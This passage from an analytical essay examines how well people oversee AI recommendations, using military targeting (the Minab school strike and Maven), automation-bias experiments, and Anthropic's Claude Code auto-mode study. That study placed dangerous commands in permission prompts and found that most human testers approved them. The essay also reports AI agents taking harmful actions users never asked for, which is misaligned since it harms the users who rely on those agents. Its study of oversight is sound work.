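2. An intelligence directorate uses satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets. It also keeps "no-strike" lists of buildings such as schools.
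3. A weapons specialist matches targets with the munitions available.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of possible strikes, and the commander decides.
5. Planning staff turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff turn the plan into orders for the units that will carry out the strikes.

Unlike in the constructed case, people therefore start this process. But the commander's request draws on records that analysts may have written many years earlier, and whoever wrote them has already shaped the options.

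The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, speeds up several of these stages. According to Defense One, it generates targets, matches them with munitions and assesses strike damage. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that it combines more than 150 data inputs. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems, but with Maven could identify a target and choose how to attack it on one screen. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites Bloomberg interviews with people familiar with the Pentagon's review, who said that before the Iran campaign, staff finished in minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours.

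Forecast International cautions that outsiders are partly guessing at how Maven is built. It also argues that "AI targeting system" is the wrong name for Maven, since only some of its parts use AI.

Accounts of what Claude did inside Maven conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One, following Joshi, writes that Claude does not recommend targets directly but helps to coordinate Maven's other modules, rather like a sophisticated interface. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude scans and summarises documents. Some of this disagreement may be about wording, since an officer who typed a request to Claude and received a list compiled by other software could easily say that Claude had suggested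 the targets. The public record doesn't settle which account is right. By May, according to Klare, the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from supplying the military and recruited other AI companies to replace it.

The official position is much clearer about who decides, as Pentagon policy requires people to select every target. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command and ran the campaign, as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". According to Albergotti, reviewers other than the lawyer and the commander would normally look over each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check on whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A separate team maps where civilians live and work and looks for less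 dangerous ways to carry out an attack.

The process therefore gave people several chances to refuse, but none of them stopped a strike on a primary school on the first day of the war.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the death toll differ. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 teachers, and Amnesty International's count of 156 people, 120 of them children. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, reports at least 157 killed and at least 95 wounded. Bloomberg's September investigation put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

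The Pentagon has not published its own investigation, so most of the detail comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN and other news organisations. They broadly agree that the error began with the main American database, which still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The school building had once belonged to an IRGC compound. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Images from 2018 show brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

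At least one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but that tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times and nobody corrected the entry, according to The Decoder. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in data. Its automated replacement is years late.

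The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is a little odd, because images from about 2019 should have shown a football pitch that commercial satellites had photographed in 2018. Perhaps the officials had worse images or didn't recognise what they were looking at. Either way, the age of the images seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

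The military's targeting software also carried alerts on records that needed re-checking, but senior commanders bypassed them, CNN reported in July. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Analysts didn't have time to update every record, so they updated those of mobile and more threatening sites first, which left fixed sites such as this one largely unverified (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). That order was defensible, since a missile launcher can move overnight, but it risked missing changes in how a building was used.

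Other checks had become weaker or may never have happened. Aydogan reports that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian protection team from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site before the attack. It is unclear whether Central Command ordered the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

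### Whether to blame the AI

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that people, not AI, were at fault. They said the compound had probably been on a list analysts had compiled over decades. AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets, and this was a known building. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Officials gave the New York Times a similar account the same month and called it "human error in wartime".

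The September findings complicate this view but don't reverse it. According to Zee News, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting doesn't show that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

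These accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake and people approved the strike, but some of them seem to have checked less because they thought the software was checking for them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they lowered E because they believed e was high. It may well have been high for the tasks Maven was built to do, but it was close to zero for determining whether this building was still a military site.

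The model is of little help in anticipating this, because it assumes that an agent who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing. That assumption doesn't hold for an outdated record. The school's entry looked like one for a real base, apart from an alert that the information was old, and commanders had decided to set such alerts aside.

The Pentagon's investigators may know more about how much each failure mattered. An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, according to Cohen, and Central Command has held them since. Cohen's sources say it has also let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although the material could help commanders avoid repeating the mistake. A US official told CNN that the delay was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. Until the findings are public, any division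 of blame among the database, the commanders and the software is provisional.

### Errors in the data itself

One lesson holds however the blame falls. A reviewer who sees only the data behind a proposal cannot detect an error in that data.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 target records is out of date but still lists the target as a "military facility". A reviewer cannot tell from the record alone whether it is still true, so about 10 in 1,000 targets will be wrong no matter how many people read the records. If one person instead compares each record with a new photograph and spots nine out of ten changes, about 1 of those 10 errors will remain.

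The arithmetic is the same whether a machine or a person made the proposal. Before Maven, a staff officer working by hand from the same database could have put the school on the list, and a lawyer reading the same entry would have had no more reason to object. Maven probably made the problem worse by helping the military propose targets faster than people could get fresh evidence about them, which is how Defense One interprets the strike.

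The approvers also bear some responsibility. They couldn't tell from the entry that the building was a school, but if CNN's sources are right, they could tell that the entry was old, and they had the authority to wait for a new photograph.

Software can also bring in evidence from outside the database. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare the database automatically with public services such as Google Maps and pass any anomalies to a person. Since the strike, Palantir has added tools to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. In the model's terms, such tools make checking easier and should raise E, but they could also lower it again if officers assume that a target with no anomaly is safe to strike.

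The board in the constructed case could make the same mistake even if it was very diligent. Suppose the clock at one telescope was running a few seconds slow when the telescope photographed the asteroid. Every position it recorded would have the wrong time, and the AI system would calculate a slightly wrong orbit. If the board hired ten astronomers to repeat the calculation from the same file, they would all get the same wrong orbit.

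## How people review a machine's recommendation

An AI system's recommendation can contain a mistake even when the data are sound, and the board in the constructed case may have everything it needs to spot it. Psychologists have studied people in this position for decades, first with cockpit automation and more recently with language models. In recent experiments, people accepted wrong output in anywhere from 8% to 86% of cases, so the outcome depends heavily on who is reviewing and how the question is presented to them.

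### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, over other available evidence. People commit an error of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Researchers have found both types of error in aviation and monitoring tasks with older, non-AI automation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

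The board in the constructed case would make an error of commission if it launched at an asteroid that was going to miss. It would make an error of omission if it never asked about a second asteroid because the system had flagged only one. The Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence also risked errors of omission.

Experiments on AI advice have produced much more evidence about errors of commission, where people accept a wrong recommendation, than about errors of omission, where they fail to look for something nobody showed them. Commission is easier to test because a researcher can plant a wrong answer and count how many people accept it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe both errors but could measure only commission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers.

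A well-known explanation is that attention is limited. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and traced both complacency and automation bias to the way people divide their attention. People with other things to do will look least at whatever usually goes right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal also checks less as the agent improves, but only as far as is worthwhile, while people with automation bias cut back further.

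The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues write that when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. By contrast, two accidents with Patriot missiles killed three people in 2003. According to Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, those accidents began with an error in an automated aid, and the crews' established practice was to leave the automated settings on.

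### When trust is justified

Horowitz and Kahn define automation bias as relying on a system more than its reliability justifies. Someone who follows a machine's recommendation is therefore not necessarily biased, and we have to know how reliable the system is before we can call their trust excessive.

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time, while its reviewer is right 80% of the time on her own. If their mistakes are independent, then out of 100 questboth are right on 76, only the system is right on 19, only the reviewer is right on 4, and both are wrong on 1. They disagree on 23 questions, and the system is right on 19 of those. The reviewer would get 95 questions right if she always accepted the system's answer and 80 if she always kept her own.

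The reviewer who always accepts the system's advice accepts all five of its wrong answers. She would get the worst possible score in an experiment that measured only how often people followed wrong advice, but she would still get more answers right than the colleague who never follows it.

To beat 95, she needs some idea of which disagreements she is right about. Suppose she feels certain in three of the four cases where she alone is right, and in only one of the 19 where the system alone is right. If she overrules the system only in those four cases where she feels certain, she gets 97 right. Human review can improve on a much better machine, but only if the reviewer's confidence is a good guide to when she is right.

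Now suppose the system is only guessing and is right half the time. The reviewer disagrees with it on 50 questions and is right on 40 of them, so she should almost never defer to it. A habit of deferring that is sensible with the first system would be disastrous here, and a reviewer may be unable to tell which kind she is using.

### One dangerous command among many

Claude Code is a programming tool in which Anthropic's model writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve such actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the company's evidence that the automated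 check is safer than a typical user's review.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

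The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the check had allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow from those totals:

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
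| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If the testers and the check had both reviewed every command, and either could have stopped it, they would have caught 943, only six more than the check caught alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, compared with about 15% of the rest, perhaps because those 116 were the least obvious.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands over time, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain all of that decline. People who click through quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment for the dangerous prompt at random. Fatigue also can't explain why testers approved most of the dangerous commands when they had only just started. A board that meets once would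 avoid the later decline but could still approve dangerous proposals as readily as testers did at the start.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports how many dangerous commands the check caught in this experiment but not how many harmless ones it would have blocked, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

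The company's data on real use are less controlled but in some ways more relevant. Users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents. A plan is more like the proposals a board receives, because it comes less often and sets the direction for the work that follows. Users may reject a sound plan because they want something slightly different, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch. Still, the difference between the two rates suggests that people who approve small requests with little thought may consider a large one more carefully.

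Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

About 62% of users had already either switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts disabled. If an organisation asks people for consent too often, they may therefore start giving it in advance.

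Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A single rare decision is very different from the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon, and we can learn little from the experiment about how well people would make one.

### Simulated strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested a decision with much higher stakes, though with a scripted robot rather than a modern language model. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked as enemies and four as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. After hearing the robot's recommendation, they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile or withdraw. The researchers had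 reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

The robot's opinion was random. It introduced itself as fallible, but nobody told the participants that it was guessing.

In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where a robot disagreed with them. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% at first to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In an online version with 423 people, participants changed their identification in 67.3% of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is below chance. They also reversed their decisions on whether to kill about as often as they reversed their identifications.

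The robot was the guessing system from the arithmetic above, but participants treated it as if it were the good one. In the online experiment, they rated its ability at this task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Deferring to the robot would have been sensible if it had been that much better. But participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they had no record to base those ratings on. The constructed board would have a similar problem if its AI system had never planned a real deflection.

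People deferred mostly when they were unsure. Those who kept their answers had started with an average confidence of about 66 out of 100, compared with about 49 for those who changed them. Deferring is more reasonable when you know little, but a board of non-specialists will know little about almost everything in a technical briefing.

The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their minds in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid that talked and gestured, and in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box, so a written report may be nearly as persuasive as a talking robot.

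Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't resemble real military targeting, and their participants were not soldiers. The images also flashed by so quickly that participants had only a faint memory to rely on. A board with documents and several days to read them should be harder to sway. People may also defer more in one direction than the other, since participants who had first seen a civilian were less willing to change their minds than those who had first seen an enemy.

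### Aircraft identification, with civilians and cadets

In an earlier experiment, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task with answers that were easier to check. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using a guide to its wings and tail. They then received a suggestion, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was sometimes wrong.

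People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers in response to its advice. They switched about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. The differences are modest, and switching was not necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was right. People also switched more often when the task was harder and less often when they had done well during practice.

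Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from the earlier study. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the guide. Civilians followed wrong advice in 9.0% of those rounds and cadets in 3.9%, but those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, civilians followed it in an estimated 18.2% of rounds and cadets in 8.3%, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

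The cadets were also better at distinguishing good advisers from poor ones. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing and training as for one still being tested, while the civilians changed theirs about as often for either. Responding to an adviser's quality in this way is closer to justified trust than simply following advice less often.

The comparison can't establish that military training caused the groups' difference in results. The cadets were already much better at identifying the aircraft, getting 77% right in practice compared with the civilians' 52%. The difference between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but the civilians had also taken the test three years before the cadets did. The results may also not apply to officers working through a day's target list, since the cadets were volunteers taking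 a twelve-minute survey.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and they conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. That figure probably overstates people's distrust, because it counts all participants who didn't switch answers as rejecting correct advice, apparently including many who already agreed with it. The cadets completed 2,360 rounds, of which half were easy and about 44% came with AI advice. That makes about 519 easy rounds with advice, and the published comparison covers 516, so it seems to leave out hardly any of the rounds in which the AI confirmed the participant's first answer.

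### Language models and medical specialists

Language models give reasons as well as answers, and the reasons are usually fluent. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and access to an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that, across 1,372 participants, people accepted the assistant's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people got only about 31% of the puzzles right when the advice was faulty, and that access to the assistant made them more confident even when it was wrong.

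Shaw and Nave gave half the participants in one experiment only 30 seconds for each puzzle, and in another they offered incentives for doing well. Faulty advice lowered accuracy in every condition. People who enjoy thinking hard and people who scored well on unfamiliar problems resisted it better. So a board might benefit from choosing its members carefully, although even good reasoners can't check an orbit the way they can check a puzzle.

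Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a wrong recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

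The radiologists had good reason to think the system was better than it was, because a system that was wrong 30% of the time would get its first ten answers right only about once in 35 attempts. The researchers had deliberately built up the radiologists' trust before exposing them to errors. Real systems can mislead people in a similar way by accident, if they perform well on ordinary cases and then fail on an unusual one.

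Specialists in another study deferred to the AI far less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. They changed their answer to match the AI's in only 67 of 560 assessments. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

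The accuracy of the advice matters at least as much as the character of the person receiving it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped them greatly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were on their own. The paper also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that an explanation from the AI doesn't reliably help and can even increase trust in a wrong answer.

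Reviewers also defer more when disagreeing takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions if doing so required extra effort. This problem is severe for the constructed board, whose members can approve a plan by raising their hands, but have to explain why if they think it is wrong, and perhaps find another plan before the launch window closes.

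Long experience with a system may make reviewers less useful as a check on it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same errors when they later worked without it. The earlier arithmetic assumed that reviewer and machine make independent mistakes. If the board learned what a dangerous asteroid looks like from years of the system's own briefings, the two would tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that the recommendation was right.

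### Twenty seconds per target

Outside experiments, human review may take very little time. During the war in Gaza, the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to search data on thousands of Palestinians and produce suspected targets. Intelligence staff reportedly sometimes spent just 20 seconds verifying a target before authorising a strike (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). Harding also quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, who said that Lavender made errors in 10% of cases.

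Kahn and colleagues dispute the first claim. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they write that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, responsibility shifts to the commanders, but much of the worry remains. Accepting a 10% error rate as policy is a real decision rather than automation bias, and it is a terrible one for the people wrongly on the list.

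Whether a review is too short depends on what the reviewer was supposed to check. Someone might need only 20 seconds to compare two addresses, but probably couldn't establish in that time whether a particular man is a combatant, unless other people had already done the work and the reviewer was only confirming it.

Time per target also depends on how many people a military assigns to the job. Harding reports that the United States carried out 5,500 strikes on Iran in the first 11 days of the 2026 war, or 500 a day. About 63 people working eight-hour shifts could give each of those targets an hour, while twenty people could give each one about 19 minutes. Before the war, an American unit using Maven needed only twenty people to match the targeting performance of a cell that had once relied on more than two thousand, according to Kahn and colleagues. The Pentagon could have used some of that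 saving to check targets more carefully, but it seems to have used much of it to strike more targets.

### When people overrule a better machine

So far most of the evidence concerns people who trusted a machine too much. But if a system is usually right, people who overrule it will often make things worse, and an organisation that encourages this may be proud of its human oversight even though that oversight causes mistakes.

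*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians. All of them had the usual reference materials, and half could also use a language model. Access to the model did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. However, the model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, and also scored higher than the physicians who could use it. Those physicians must have disregarded some of its good answers or failed to elicit them.

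This test used written cases, which suit a language model better than real patients on a ward do. Later results for physicians working with a model have been somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites another randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and work suggesting larger gains when physicians were trained to use such tools. Adding a person does not always make a machine's decisions worse, but it may not make them more accurate either.

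An inattentive person does much less damage if they can only refuse a machine's proposal than if they can also override its warnings. In Anthropic's figures, the two reviewers together stop 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands if the tester can only add a refusal. If the tester has the final say on both approvals and refusals, the number drops to 143, assuming testers would have approved the same commands even after a warning. A warning would surely have made some of them reconsider, so the real drop would be smaller.

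The constructed board can refuse a launch that the system recommends. This is the safer kind of power, but refusing is also dangerous when an asteroid is on the way. A board that rejected a sound plan because its members disliked taking orders from a computer could do more harm than one that approved everything.

A board that wants to be right as often as possible should therefore defer to the system when the system has a much better record than the board's members and they have no new evidence. The asteroid's orbit is probably one such case. The board should keep to its own judgment when it has information the system lacks, as JPL's drivers did when they had photographs of the sand ripples. In cases between these, it needs to know how often the system has been wrong before, and on what kinds of questions.

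### Accuracy needs a goal to measure it by

The questions in all of these experiments had correct answers. The aircraft was friendly or hostile, and the command was dangerous or harmless. A launch decision also depends on how bad one kind of mistake is compared with another, and that judgment can't be checked against a correct answer.

Suppose that failing to launch a necessary mission is R times as bad as launching a needless one. If the probability that the mission is necessary is p, the board should launch when pR is greater than 1 − p, or in other words when

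p > 1 / (R + 1).

If the system's designers set R at 1,000, it will recommend a launch whenever the probability is above about 0.1%. If the board thinks R should be 99, it will want to launch only above 1%. Suppose the system reports a probability of 0.5%, and every astronomer agrees. The system will recommend a launch, but the board, on its own values, should refuse. Better telescopes might change the 0.5% estimate, but they can't settle what R should be, which depends on how much people would give up to avoid a small chance of catastrophe and on who would bear the burden.

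An AI system could arguably also become better than the board at setting R, perhaps by working out what the members would choose if they had a year to think, or by noticing that they had weighed two similar risks differently. That might be very useful, but we would be judging the system by how well it captured the members' values, so the standard would still come from them. If the system used some other standard, it would not be enough to claim that it was more accurate. Somebody would have to explain why that standard should bind the people affected.

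People's judgements about such trade-offs are also easy to sway. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with an adviser for three months, 41 with a robot and 21 with a person. The cadets then had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Their options ranged from saving all the civilians, with six million deaths in total, to sacrificing them all, with four million.

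Each cadet first chose without advice. The adviser then recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers. When the adviser next recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original answers. The robot adviser had almost the same influence as the human one, at 49% and 48% respectively.

The cadets had learned nothing new about the war since their previous choice. Some may have been thinking it through properly, since each recommendation drew attention to something that matters. But every cadet received advice, so we can't tell how many would have changed their minds if simply asked again. Tossell and colleagues at least give a board reason to be cautious about taking its priorities from the same adviser, machine or human, that recommends the plan.

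People can defer to a machine on facts and still keep control over their values. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They are concerned about people ending up with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit what they care about, rather than about deference itself. They found a severe risk of any of these in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher approval ratings than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. People may therefore not object when a machine takes over a judgement that they would later want to make themselves.

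## How a board votes, and whether it can refuse

Most experiments on AI advice test people one at a time, but the board in the constructed case has seven members. Together they can catch mistakes that each member would probably miss alone. How much this helps depends on whether they judge separately and how many must object to stop the launch.

### Seven judgements or one

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. His jury theorem covers a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. If the members judge independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and a larger group does better still. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes such results as the technical core of the argument that democracies tend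 to reach correct decisions.

If each of seven members is right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever four or more of them are. The probabilities of exactly four, five, six and seven correct votes add up to

0.227 + 0.318 + 0.247 + 0.082 = 0.874.

The board is therefore right about 87% of the time. If every member is instead briefed by the same AI system, which is right 80% of the time, and votes as it recommends, the board is also right 80% of the time. The board becomes less accurate even though each member becomes more accurate, because all seven votes now repeat a single recommendation.

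Real members would probably follow the system on some questions but not others. The middle row of this table assumes that each member independently follows the system half the time and otherwise relies on her own judgement, which is right 70% of the time.

| How often each member follows the AI | Each member is right | Majority is right | Majority is right when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
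| Never | 70% | 87% | 87% |
| Half the time | 75% | 83% | 20% |
| Always | 80% | 80% | 0% |

The middle row is worrying because members think for themselves half the time but correct only one in five of the system's mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. The briefing is an example, since it raises members' competence and lowers their independence. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, proves that positive correlation between votes makes a jury of equally able members less reliable. Adding members to such a jury can make it worse, up to a certain size.

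The AI can still help the board. If the system were right 95% of the time, seven people who copied it would be right more often than seven who didn't. Even at 80%, it could help a lot if the members voted first and used its answer only to settle 4–3 splits. They would then be right about 91% of the time, as long as the system's mistakes were unrelated to theirs. But that figure assumes each member is right 70% of the time without a briefing, and the members of the constructed board may not be. They are not astronomers, and most of what they know about this asteroid comes from the system.

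### How many objections stop a launch

A majority vote amplifies whatever the typical member tends to do, including make mistakes. If seven members voted independently and each were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 29% of the time. Majority voting is therefore a poor way to catch flaws that most people miss.

To see how poor, borrow the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, purely for illustration, as the chance that each board member catches a flawed proposal. If the members judge independently, at least four of them catch it in about 0.85% of cases. At least one of them catches it in

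1 − (1 − 0.136)⁷ = 0.64,

or 64% of cases. If a single objection stops the launch, the same seven people catch about 75 times as many flawed proposals.

They also stop more good ones. Assume that each member wrongly objects to a sound proposal 5% of the time:

| Objections needed to stop the launch | Flawed proposals stopped | Sound proposals stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 30% |
| 2 | 24% | 4% |
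| 3 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 4 (a majority) | 0.85% | 0.02% |

If 1 in 20 proposals is flawed, a board that switched from majority voting to letting any one member veto a launch would block about 32 more flawed proposals and about 286 more sound ones out of every 1,000. The switch is worth making only if launching a flawed proposal does at least nine times as much harm as blocking a sound one. That could easily be true of a missile strike on a building that may be a school. It is probably false for an asteroid mission, where blocking a sound proposal could be the worst possible mistake. If an objection only delays the launch for a day while somebody takes another measurement, a false alarm does very little harm, so the switch is easier to justify.

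The 64% also depends on members spotting flaws independently, which they don't do if they all read the same briefing. If only half of all flaws leave a trace in the briefing, and each member spots 27.2% of those, each member still catches 13.6% of flaws overall, but a single-veto board catches 45% instead of 64%. Adding members can't raise that above 50%, because nobody can spot a flaw that leaves no trace. A majority vote catches about 5%, slightly more than before, because when one member can see a flaw, the others are more likely to see it too.

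The arithmetic does not account for how people may vote differently under a different rule. A member who knows that she alone can stop a mission may keep quiet about a doubt that she would have voiced as one of four. If she does object, everyone who wants the launch knows whose mind they have to change.

### Facts that only one member knows

Discussion lets members tell each other what the others don't know, but groups often fail to use it this way. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose between imaginary candidates for student president. They divided the information so that no member could identify the best candidate from her own notes, although the group could by pooling everything. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Most groups failed to identify the best candidate, and many later experiments have found that groups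 spend most of their time on what everyone already knows.

The constructed board could easily face a hidden profile. Suppose the briefing contains three reasons to launch, and each of the seven members knows a different reason to wait. Every member sees three reasons to launch and one to wait, so all seven arrive in favour of launching, even though together they know seven reasons to wait.

A board's discussion can favor widely known facts even if no member hides anything. If each of seven members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact they all know has a 92% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact only one knows. Members also hear the shared facts from several people, which may make those facts seem better supported than they are.

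Groups are also prone to diffusion of responsibility, in which people do less when they think that others could act. John Darley and Bibb Latané found in 1968 that students who overheard what sounded like a seizure were less likely to fetch help if they believed that other students could hear it too. On a board, each member may assume that a colleague has read the technical appendix. If this lowers each member's chance of catching a flaw from 13.6% to 5%, a seven-member single-veto board catches 30% of flaws instead of 64%. That is still more than the 13.6% one careful reader would catch, but the board's seven reviews involve much less attention than seven careful ones.

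### An AI adviser in the cabinet

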